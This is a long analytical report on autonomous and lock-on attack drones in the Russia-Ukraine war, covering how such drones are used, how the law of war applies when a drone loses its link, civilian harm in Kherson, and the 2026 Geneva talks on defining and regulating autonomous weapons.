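On 3 July 2026, two days after reporting the first autonomous Molniya, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using them on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. Two days is too short to establish a trend, but there may have been more of them than he had seen, since Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones there since May. Digi24 also reports him as saying that autonomous target selection was at an early stage of combat testing in both armies.

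At a briefing on 29 October, he said that dozens of such Molniyas were attacking on the Zaporizhzhia front every day. In the week that began that day, Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Molniyas and Lancets on the whole front, or about 1,135 a day. Dozens a day is a lot for a new technology, but only two to nine per cent of that total if "dozens" means anything from 24 to 99.

The count may include drones that don't choose their targets. From the ground, a Molniya that emits no radio signal looks the same whether it is searching for a tank or following a programmed route, and crews can tell which it was doing only if they recover its computer. Beskrestnov also said that a drone launched from Crimea had found and struck a Ukrainian port facility by itself, but a port doesn't move, so accurate navigation might have been enough.

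Savanevskyi was more cautious that month. He told LB.ua that it was probably hard to call Russia's use of AI weapons massive, though he didn't have the full picture. He said Ukrainians learn of a new Russian device every two or three weeks, after one lands or fails to explode. He expects Russia to expand production very quickly once it has something stable. The many recognition errors that Rob Lee described in December suggest that Russia doesn't have a stable system yet.

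Most Molniyas probably still have pilots. According to Lenta.ru, Beskrestnov reported in July that Russian forces had begun using Gerbera long-range drones to control Molniyas, which would be unnecessary if the Molniyas did not need a link.

### The Bumblebee and its pilot

It can be hard to tell from a drone's description whether the pilot or the drone chooses the target. One example is Ukraine's Bumblebee, the quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's venture that the pilot Lipa used against a building. Online.ua's *A monster has been created*, which retells a New York Times report from the turn of 2026, states that such drones take off by themselves, hover, fly to enemy positions, recognise Russian targets and carry out the final strike. The article also calls them semi-autonomous.

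In March 2026 the Khartiia Brigade said its Bumblebee drones use software that can pick out a specific target from a stored collection, lock on and guide the drone to impact. The drone can operate with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua. "Without a pilot" might mean only that nobody steers after lock-on, or that the drone can search and attack with nobody watching.

Lipa and a colleague had agreed on the building before he flipped the switch, so his attack involved more human control than either description suggests. His case is consistent with the other accounts if the software flies the drone and recognises the target while a person approves it. None of these accounts describes a Bumblebee attacking something nobody had approved.

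As with the Hornet, the limit here may be the crew's policy rather than the drone's ability. Jamming gives crews a reason to relax such a policy, because if the link fails before the operator has approved a target, they lose the drone unless they have allowed the software to continue.

Some developers are uneasy about drones that choose their own targets. Nazar Bihun, a physicist who writes targeting software, told the Times that he thought they had "created a monster" and wasn't sure where it would lead. He is apparently the Nazar Bigun who heads the guidance company NORDA Dynamics.

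### The tests in Crimea

In an interview that The New York Times published at the end of July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Fedorov had been Ukraine's defence minister for six months until President Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July. According to Rzeczpospolita, the tests took place in the months before the interview, and the targets were fuel depots and military equipment.

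Fuel depots make sense as a first target for such software because the tanks are large, they don't move, and their round shape stands out from above. Russia seems to have picked propane tanks for the same reasons, though at a petrol station in a city.

Rzeczpospolita quotes Fedorov as saying that the tests killed no civilians, while Meduza writes that no deaths from them had been reported. Both statements are hard to check because Russia controls Crimea, and a drone without a link can't show its crew who was near the target when it hit. Ukraine would need another drone, satellite pictures or Russian reports to find out. In the published summaries, Fedorov gave no number of flights, hits or wrong targets.

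He has first-hand knowledge, because he was minister during the tests. But he was out of office when he spoke, and he has since acquired a commercial interest. By the end of September he had founded a defence company that aims to field wide networks of armed robots and sensors, according to C4ISRNET's *Former Ukraine defense minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026).

Fedorov sees machine-chosen targets as the next stage of the war. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* reports that he expects autonomous drones that attack by themselves to replace remotely piloted ones, and eventually to fight each other. In a later interview with The Washington Post, which appears in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA*, he said his greatest worry was that Russia and its allies would be faster to build drones with no communication links.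 He wants Ukraine to build them first and regulate them afterwards.

The Fourth Law forecast in 2025 that drones would reach full autonomy by the end of 2026. When LB.ua asked in October whether the forecast still held, Savanevskyi said that all the parts were developing quickly but that he could not comment on the date.

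## Telling civilians from military targets once contact is lost

The main written rules on whom and what an army may attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it. The treaty covers any attack from the air on people or objects on land, including one by a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

### The rules

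| Article | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 48 | Armies must always distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only the military ones |
| 50(1) | A person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian |
| 51 | Nobody may attack civilians, use a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain |
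| 52 | An object is military only if its nature, location, purpose or use helps the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite advantage; in doubt, a house or school counts as civilian |
| 41 | Nobody may attack soldiers who clearly surrender, are already captured or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, unless they fight on or try to escape |
| 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low |
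| 57(2)(b) | An army must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, has special protection (as an ambulance does), or that civilian harm would be excessive |

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

The word "feasible" gives commanders some discretion. *Precautions in attack*, a reference page from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists considerations that can affect what is feasible, including the urgency of the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are, the danger to the attacker's own troops and the alternatives. A crew with a fibre-optic drone ready to fly could keep watching a truck in a village street until impact, so it would need a good reason to use lock-on there. On an empty road 100 kilometres behind the front, beyond the reach of any cable, lock-on may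 be the most careful option.

The ICRC also lists the duty to cancel an attack as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The duty applies when a problem "becomes apparent". A crew that has lost its video feed learns nothing more, so it can hardly break this rule in the last seconds. Its legal duties apply earlier, when it chooses the weapon, the place and the moment of lock-on.

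Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, says attackers must take account of changes on the ground as well as earlier estimates of civilian harm. A crew that expects to lose its video feed can only do this in advance, by judging what is likely to change over the next 20 or 40 seconds.

### What can change between lock-on and impact

Losing contact matters only if an operator with a working link could have seen the change and reacted in time. The table shows how large three objects appear in a 1,280-pixel-wide image, through the wide lens used in earlier examples, as a drone approaches at 25 metres a second.

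| Distance | Time left | Car, 4.5 m long | Red cross, 1 m wide | Raised arm, 10 cm thick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 seconds | 10 pixels | 2 pixels | less than 1 |
| 100 m | 4 seconds | 29 pixels | 6 pixels | less than 1 |
| 50 m | 2 seconds | 58 pixels | 13 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 20 m | under 1 second | 144 pixels | 32 pixels | 3 pixels |

If the operator needs two seconds to notice a change, decide and steer away, he cannot respond to anything that becomes visible only in the last 50 metres.

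Civilians may enter the scene. If a family car pulls up beside a parked army truck when the drone is still 250 metres away, the operator sees a second shape about 12 pixels long and has ten seconds to act, which is enough. A pedestrian is harder to see, at only three pixels wide from 100 metres. The truck remains a lawful target in both cases, but the operator has to judge again whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. If the link has failed, nobody makes that judgement and the drone hits the truck with the car beside it.

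A soldier who wants to surrender may have only a drone to surrender to. CSIS opens its study with a captured Russian who said he had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. In this camera's image, however, a raised arm is one pixel thick two seconds before impact. Even an operator with a perfect link would usually see it too late, unless he approached slowly or had a second drone watching. Article 41 protects a soldier whom the attacker recognised, or should have recognised, as surrendering, but a crew without a picture could reasonably say that it could not have recognised him.

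It also matters what the drone has locked on to. If a truck's driver climbs out with his hands up, the truck is still a lawful target, and the treaty's test of excessive harm doesn't count him because it covers only civilians. But a drone that has locked on to the driver himself attacks someone who has become protected since lock-on.

Wounded soldiers raise a similar problem. Heorhii Volkov's unit finds AI targeting most useful against vehicles that are already burning, which may have wounded soldiers in or beside them. A second strike may bring a military advantage if the vehicle can still be repaired, but if it is a wreck, the strike destroys nothing of value and may kill people whom Article 41 protects. A pilot who can see the vehicle up close can tell these situations apart more easily than one who marked a plume of smoke from a kilometre away.

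A vehicle the operator has locked onto may turn out to be an ambulance. At a kilometre it is four or five pixels long, and no emblem is visible. At 100 metres a one-metre red cross is six pixels wide, and an operator with a clear digital picture can react with about two seconds to spare. With a grainy analogue picture, he might not see the cross in time. If he locked on from too far away to identify the vehicle, the fault lies mainly in the decision to lock on, because he had a duty to verify the target before attacking.

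Finally, the tracker may slip on to a nearby object. An operator who still has a video link can see this and, if the system allows it, correct the lock or break off the attack. This is easy with ten seconds left, but locks are most likely to drift in the last seconds, when a link helps little. A drone without a link hits whatever the tracker has locked on to, which may be a bush or a passing civilian car.

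A reconnaissance drone overhead can show the crew any of these changes much earlier and more clearly, but this helps only while the attack drone's control link works.

### The comparison with shells and missiles

Defenders of lock-on point out that armies have long used weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells. A soldier who fires a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, locks it on to a vehicle before launch and can take cover while it steers itself. They argue that if the law accepts these weapons, it should also accept a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator marked.

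A lock-on drone reaches a parked target in roughly the time a long-range shell takes to land, so their flight times are mostly comparable. A Javelin usually takes well under half a minute. The flight times are no longer comparable when the drone chases a vehicle that is driving away, which can take minutes.

Unlike a shell, a lock-on drone follows an object. If a crew fires a shell from 15 kilometres away at a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour, the truck will be more than 600 metres further on when the shell lands, and the shell may hit whoever is standing where the crew expected the truck to be. A drone locked on to the truck would spare that place but explode wherever the truck had gone. A gunner knows roughly where his shell will fall and can check that spot for civilians beforehand, but the drone's crew has to consider every place the truck could reach.

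The Javelin is the closer comparison because it also follows an object. But if it loses a tank, it has a few seconds of flight left and normally cannot look for another. A drone with a recogniser can keep searching and select a different truck, which neither a shell nor a Javelin can do.

A Javelin costs well over $100,000, so armies tend to save it for tanks, which don't look like civilian vehicles. The guided FPV drone that Vyriy sold for about $448 is cheap enough to use against vans and pickups, which civilians also drive.

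Even a low error rate also leads to many wrong strikes when drones are used in large numbers. If half of the 50,000 Shrike drones ordered for Ukraine complete an attack, and one attack in 200 hits the wrong object, there would be 125 wrong strikes. At the same rate, a few hundred missiles would cause only one or two. The rate is invented for this example because nobody has published a real one.

The comparison with shells is therefore a good defence of the basic method. A drone with lock-on can be aimed at a specific military object more accurately than an unguided shell, so Article 51 does not rule out the method as indiscriminate. The comparison is a weaker defence of long chases, of drones that search again after losing their target, and of attacks where the crew could have used a weapon it could still control. It also doesn't justify a drone attack on a village street that a careful commander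 wouldn't shell.

### Whether better aim spares civilians

Supporters argue that guided drones can protect civilians better than older weapons. As Rzeczpospolita summarizes their case, a well-trained system can be more precise than traditional ammunition, and an autonomous drone can assess the scene just before impact, which a shell or unguided bomb cannot.

Autonomous drones can reduce some of the danger to civilians. A standard 155-millimetre artillery shell contains about seven kilograms of explosive, against at most 1.5 on the FPV drones that Jajcay flew, so a drone that hits its target endangers a smaller area. Better guidance also means that fewer drones miss and come down elsewhere. In the earlier hypothetical example, where lock-on raises the hit rate from 15 to 45 per cent, the number of failed drones for every hit falls from nearly six to just over one. CSIS adds that automatic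 recognition makes up for tired, stressed or unskilled operators, any of whom could mistake a delivery van for a military vehicle.

The claim about a last look at the scene is weaker. A simple tracker can't assess a scene. A recogniser can check that the truck is still a truck, but to protect a child beside it, the software would also have to recognise the child and be set to turn away. That is possible in principle, but no maker of these drones seems to advertise it. Without that function, the extra seconds of camera footage improve the drone's aim but don't help it avoid civilians.

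Accuracy also helps only if the operator marked the right target. If the operator marked an ambulance, a drone that works as designed will hit it. A tired pilot who mistakes a bus for a military vehicle makes that mistake once, but recognition software that confuses them repeats the error on every drone that carries that version.

If each hit takes fewer drones, crews may also attack more often. Civilians nearby face fewer explosions if a crew stops after fewer launches. But if it launches just as many drones and attacks three times as many vehicles, including some it would once have left alone, those civilians may be no safer. Neither army has published data that would show which has happened.

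### Kherson, where the pilots could see

A drone operator with a working video link does not necessarily spare civilians either. The clearest evidence comes from the city of Kherson, across the Dnipro river from Russian forces. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians there since July 2024, committing war crimes and murder as a crime against humanity.

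The investigators interviewed 91 residents, examined more than 300 videos and matched 124 of them to exact locations. Most of the drones were commercial models altered to drop explosives and return, and a few exploded on impact. Pilots watched through the camera, chose their targets and sometimes chased people over long distances. One drone killed a 40-year-old hospital employee in her car as she arrived for work in November 2024. Others dropped explosives on either side of a woman walking her dog. The pilots also hit ambulances, often stopping them from reaching the wounded.

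Most of the attacks happened in daylight, and in the incidents the Commission investigated there were no soldiers or military equipment nearby. Russian Telegram channels published the footage, some of it with music, and declared an area of about 45 square kilometres a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 people killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the region between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

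The Commission tried to examine Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the same province, but it could not confirm them because Russia did not give it access or answer its questions.

The attacks have since spread. A later Commission report extended its findings to the Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions and called the attacks part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out, according to the Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes*. In autumn 2026 the Commission's chairman, Erik Møse, told a meeting at the United Nations that casualties from drones near the front had risen and that Russian media were still publishing material that pointed to deliberate attacks, according to *UN* by Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026) for the Ukrainian news site Babel.

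Short-range drones killed at least 580 civilians and injured 3,000 across Ukraine in 2025, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2026). In May 2026 they killed at least 64 and injured 539, the highest monthly toll from such drones up to that point, as the Kyiv Independent's *UN records highest civilian casualty toll in Ukraine since 2022* reported. In July they killed 111 and injured 710, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

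In October, the most recent month with figures, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). All weapons together killed six people and injured 105 in the Kherson region, fewer than in previous months. The mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky may be part of the reason.

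The drone attacks on civilians in Kherson show that a human operator is not a sufficient safeguard, though this is not evidence that removing the operator would help. A drone set to attack only armoured vehicles would presumably have ignored a woman with a dog. But software limits restrain only an army that wants them, and these units wanted to hit civilians. They could have chosen another setting or trained the software differently.

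The links did at least produce evidence. The Commission could establish intent because the pilots' own videos showed how clearly they had seen their victims. A lock-on drone that loses its video link sends no pictures of its last seconds, and its operator could claim, perhaps truthfully, that he had marked a blur a kilometre away.

### When a person last judged the target

The table compares how long before impact a human last made a decision about the target. It uses the flight times given earlier, which assume a parked target for the lock-on drone.

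| Weapon | What a person last judged | Age of that judgement at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone flown by hand | The object, during the dive | A second or two |
| Lock-on drone, marked from 500 m to 2 km | The object, at lock-on | 20 to 80 seconds |
| Shell fired from 15 km | A place, or what an observer saw there | About 40 seconds, plus the time to pass on the observation and fire |
| Drone that chooses its own target | A place and a type of object, at launch | 18 to 36 minutes |

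The last row differs from the others in more than time, because in that case the crew has decided only that trucks in a certain place are probably military.

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the American military. The ICRC adds that the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. Operators of lock-on drones know the target, but if it is moving, they know only roughly when and where the strike will happen. A long chase therefore leaves them with some of the same uncertainty.

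Article 52 makes machine-chosen targets even harder to justify, because whether an object is military can depend on its use. A camera can recognise a battle tank, which is military by nature, but a fuel tank looks the same whether it supplies an army, a bus company or both. Finding out who uses it takes intelligence that a picture can't provide. If, as the evidence suggests, the software used in Zaporizhzhia had learned to recognise propane tanks, any judgement about who used the petrol station must have been made before launch.

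The legal rules on doubt about whether a person or object is civilian cause another difficulty. An expert quoted by UNN says such software heads for the object that most closely matches the images in its memory. The best match in view may still be a poor one. A developer can require a higher match score before the drone attacks, but the score measures only resemblance to training pictures, so a civilian pickup of the same model that soldiers drive would score very highly.

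UNN also quotes a warning that if a drone flies 200 kilometres by itself, a system error on the way could endanger friendly forces or civilians. A lock-on drone can make a similar error, but normally only in the last kilometre or two and against something near the object its operator marked.

### Documented errors

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a lock-on drone killing civilians because its lock slipped or the scene changed after it lost contact. The known misdirected attacks were different. A Lancet swerved into debris in January 2024, and some Hornets reportedly switched from their first target to infantry. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia involved a drone for which no operator had chosen a target.

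The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the crew often has no video of the impact. The UN mission's published figures for casualties from "short-range drones" don't separate drones flown by hand from those that steered themselves. Witnesses on the ground can't tell the difference either, so accidents and deliberate attacks may be mistaken for each other.

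Many Ukrainian lock-on attacks also take place where independent investigators cannot go. For October 2026, the UN mission verified 12 civilian deaths and 18 injuries in occupied territory. Russian authorities reported at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries there that month, but the mission could not check the vast majority of their claims. Those numbers cover all weapons and could include casualties from mistaken drone strikes on the supply roads, as well as false or exaggerated reports.

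Russian authorities reported that 250 civilians were killed and 1,596 injured inside Russia in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier (UN Ukraine, 2026). However, UN monitors find that the vast majority of civilian casualties occur in areas under Ukrainian control. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* cites an earlier UN count that attributes 89 per cent of the casualties from short-range drones to Russian attacks in those areas. The UN's limited access to Russian-controlled areas may raise that share somewhat, but is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

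### Who answers for an error

If an operator marks an ambulance that he could have identified, he is responsible, as he would be with any other weapon. The commander who approved the attack may also be responsible, because Article 57 applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack. A commander can also be at fault for sending a lock-on drone into a busy street when he had a safer choice, even if the operator did everything correctly.

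Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone's lock slips from one target to another. The war crime that the Commission found in Kherson is intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and an operator whose drone drifted from a tank to a passing car did not intend that. Article 91 of the treaty makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, so his state may still owe compensation if the attack broke the rules. If the crew took every feasible precaution and the software failed anyway, there may have been no breach, and the victims' families may have no claim against anyone.

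The first time a tracker switches from a truck to a bus, the commander can call it an accident. But if his unit's records show that this happens in one out of 20 attacks on roads with both military and civilian traffic, he knows the risk whenever he orders another attack on such a road. Good records of failures therefore make commanders easier to hold responsible, which gives armies a reason not to keep them.

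When the machine chooses the target, more people share the decision. A commander picks the area, developers pick the types of object and set the score at which the drone attacks, and the crew launches it. None of them chooses the particular object it hits. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* argues that humans remain responsible in such cases, but that responsibility becomes much harder to assign. According to Anews, a Turkish news site, the UN human rights office has also raised concerns about accountability, and it doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

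Article 36 requires the state itself to determine, before it adopts a new weapon, whether the treaty or other international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Drone software complicates this review, because developers may retrain a recogniser every few weeks to keep up with new camouflage. The same drone may then attack things that nobody considered when the state reviewed it.

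Much of the responsibility in the Zaporizhzhia case can be assigned without knowing how the software worked. If the investigators are right, people sent an armed drone, which had no radio link, to a petrol station beside an apartment building. They would have had to justify the choice of target and the danger to the residents even if a pilot had been steering.

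## How armed forces, governments and campaigners draw the line on human control

The law of war applies to whoever launches a drone, with or without a radio link. For more than a decade, governments have argued over whether weapons that choose their own targets need extra rules. They meet mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews. Whether extra rules would cover lock-on drones depends on how "autonomous weapon" is defined.

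### Three definitions applied to lock-on

The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both define autonomous weapons by whether they select their own targets once activated. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant only for targets an operator has selected. The ICRC adds that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly where it will strike.

The UN's version comes from a group of governmental experts that met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (UNODA, 2026, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, analyses the June draft in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in.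 A weapon still counts as autonomous if people have settled only a set of possible targets or their characteristics, but not if a person has preselected the target.

The adopted wording may differ in detail. On 3 September the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates to leave the definition alone for now because it might still change, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

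The table applies the definitions to the drones in this war. Its classifications are inferred from the definitions' wording, because none of the three bodies seems to have ruled publicly on any of these drones.

| Case | US Department of Defense | ICRC | UN experts' June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on, link working | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Lock-on, link lost | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, though in a long chase the user no longer knows where the strike will happen | Not autonomous, though some states wanted to include long flights |
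| Drone loses the marked truck and attacks one that looks like it | Probably semi-autonomous, if its purpose was to hit the marked truck | Arguably autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
| Machine-chosen target | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The definitions agree on ordinary lock-on because they depend on who chose the target. Losing the link changes nothing, since the choice came earlier.

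These definitions are harder to apply to a drone like the Hornet, which can choose its own targets, although by policy its crew does so. The UN draft covers weapons that "can" select targets, which suggests that the Hornet counts. But it also exempts attacks on preselected targets, so the same aircraft might fall outside the definition in one attack and inside it in another, depending on how the crew used it.

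### Losing one truck and finding another

Sari's account of the duty to verify a target shows why re-acquisition is difficult. He divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be struck is of that type. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are military but be unable to tell whether the vehicle in the picture is a launcher or an ice-cream van. An operator who preselects a target can complete all four parts before launch, but when software selects the target, it has to do the confirming after launch.

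If a drone loses sight of a truck its operator has marked, for example behind trees, it must confirm the target again without anyone watching. The operator's check still holds if the drone finds the same truck, but not if it mistakes a bus of about the same size for the truck, because nobody has checked the bus.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session, records Ireland opposing a proposal that appears to have been to insert the words "designed to". The wording matters here because a maker could then argue that its drone was designed to attack only the marked truck, whatever it did after losing track of it, whereas without those words the drone would be judged by what it can do.

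The chair had also suggested exempting attacks on a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, the ICRC, Panama and Colombia preferred "a group of specific targets". Under the chair's wording, an operator could mark a column of five trucks as a specific group and leave the drone to pick one, whereas the alternative would require him to choose each truck himself. Spain and South Korea thought the extra word added little, but it could determine whether an attack counts as autonomous when a drone follows a column behind trees.

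Ireland's delegate also said that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. She called the exemption for preselected targets a loophole. According to Panama's delegate, Brazil proposed making the exemption depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack. That would presumably exempt a 20-second attack on a parked truck but not a four-minute chase into a village. New Zealand was willing to keep the exemption if nobody took it to mean that other safeguards don't apply to such weapons.

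### What Ukraine, Russia and the United States want

Ukraine wants more autonomy because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they aimed to take people out of direct combat and let software do as much as possible, but leave the decision to strike to people. CSIS thought the human role could later shift towards more distant supervision.

CSIS found no Ukrainian legal definition of an autonomous weapon in March 2025, and Ukraine does not seem to have published one since. Without a definition, the defence ministry's assurance that a human decides on each strike could cover a commander who sends a drone to attack whatever fuel tanks it finds at a depot. The Crimean tests that Fedorov described would fit this looser meaning.

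Russia opposes new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said he saw no convincing argument for preventive bans and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said states should decide for themselves what form that control takes.

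That position is hard to hold a state to. If each government defines control for itself, Russia could say that the crew of a Molniya exercised it by choosing a petrol station before launch. Existing law would still forbid an attack on a civilian station, but no separate rule would cover how the drone found its target.

The United States also holds that existing law is enough. It has preferred non-binding guidance, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. Its own directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

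Both powers used the final week of the expert group to cut the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), changes they and some other states insisted on removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to the law of war. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it is not neutral, but Austria's delegate similarly complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control.

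### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict well enough, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC explains why in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July draft.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons that target people would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. Its proposed ban covers any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose stored target profile represents people. The ban would apply if a drone chose its own target using the person-recognition software that SkyFall is testing. It would not apply to a pilot who marks one soldier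 by hand, because the pilot would not be using an autonomous weapon.

For attacks on objects, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon strikes. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and then returns to civilian use. Earlier drafts included this limit, but the July draft left it out.

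Propane tanks at a petrol station would be off the list of permitted targets. The pickups and vans that both armies use would very likely be off it too, because civilians drive the same models. Ukraine might also lose some targets, since a fuel depot may be military solely because of who uses it.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that people can't meaningfully control. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition argued that nobody can be held meaningfully responsible without such control, and that users therefore need to understand how their weapon works. This matters at the front, where a pilot who doesn't know that his drone will look for another truck after losing the first can't judge whether it is safe to use near civilian traffic.

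### The Geneva compromise of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. The month before, 163 states had backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiating an instrument, Anews reports. At the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection could have stopped it.

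Early on Saturday, 21 November, the states agreed to give the experts another two years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons reached only a narrow agreement. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that it settled on "develop" in the mandate because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss foreign ministry's more positive account, that the states agreed to begin drafting an instrument. Izumi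 Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

There is some reason for optimism. The expert group spent years discussing elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and it now has to produce an instrument and recommend its form. But the states that blocked negotiations in November can use the same rule to block a binding protocol in 2028.

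Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as another route to a treaty. States vote there, so a large majority could start talks without Russian or American consent. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. Russia has said that moving the subject to other forums would be counterproductive, and if Russia didn't join the treaty, the law on using Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia would stay the same.

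### Whether new rules would reach lock-on drones

Nothing agreed in Geneva changes what Ukrainian or Russian crews are allowed to do now, and a new protocol is very unlikely to bind anyone before the end of 2028. If the experts keep the June definition, it would also exclude most lock-on drones. Under that definition, a quadcopter with a simple tracker that attacks the truck its pilot marked is not an autonomous weapon, even if it loses contact with the pilot.

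The doubtful case is a drone that can search for a lost target. Makers could easily keep it outside the rules by having it end the attack if it loses the marked object after the link has failed. The crew would lose some hits on trucks that drive behind trees, where guidance is already weak, but would keep nearly all of its attacks on parked vehicles and on trucks crossing open ground.

The rules would matter far more for the V2U, the autonomous Molniya and any Ukrainian drone that searches by itself. They could also matter for the Hornet if they cover what a drone can do, not only how crews use it. A policy of asking the operator first then wouldn't be enough to keep the Hornet outside the rules, and an army would have to remove its ability to choose targets or lock that mode so that crews couldn't switch it on.

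### Control without a live link

If a rule required a working link until impact, the enemy could make a drone attack forbidden by switching on a jammer. An army that obeyed the rule would lose its drones near every target protected by jammers, which would put it at a disadvantage against an army that ignored it. The rule would also forbid artillery shells and Javelin missiles, which nobody proposes to ban for that reason. Fibre-optic drones could comply, but only within reach of their cables.

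The argument is strong, but hardly anyone in Geneva is proposing the rule it opposes. The Pentagon's 2012 rule already restricted what a weapon may attack after losing communications. For weapons that choose their own targets, the ICRC would similarly limit the types of target and the duration, area and situations of use, so that a person can judge before launch whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

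For lock-on drones such limits would be easy to write, because the operator has already chosen the object. They would only need to set how long and how far the drone may follow it. The table shows how a time limit would restrict the attacker when a drone flying at 90 km/h chases a truck driving away at 60 km/h, the speeds used earlier.

| Time limit after lock-on | How far the truck can drive in that time | Farthest lock-on that still reaches the truck | Farthest lock-on against a parked truck |
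|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 500 m | 250 m | 750 m |
| 1 minute | 1 km | 500 m | 1.5 km |
| 2 minutes | 2 km | 1 km | 3 km |

A crew can look over 500 metres of road before it attacks, but hardly two kilometres. The 30-second limit is therefore the easiest to defend legally, but it also restricts attacks the most. To catch a truck that is driving away, the pilot would have to lock on from within 250 metres, where a portable jammer may already have cut the video feed. One minute looks like a workable compromise on these figures, and armies could allow more on roads where they know there is no civilian traffic. The limit makes almost no difference against parked targets.

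The limits matter much more when a machine chooses the target, because no person has looked at the object. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari doubts that they can fully make up for this. He argues that if the law requires a person to make every judgement about a target, and a person can do so only before launch, then no weapon that picks its own target could be lawful, because at launch there is no particular object to judge. The ICRC wants to ban only some of these weapons, so Sari thinks its position contradicts itself.

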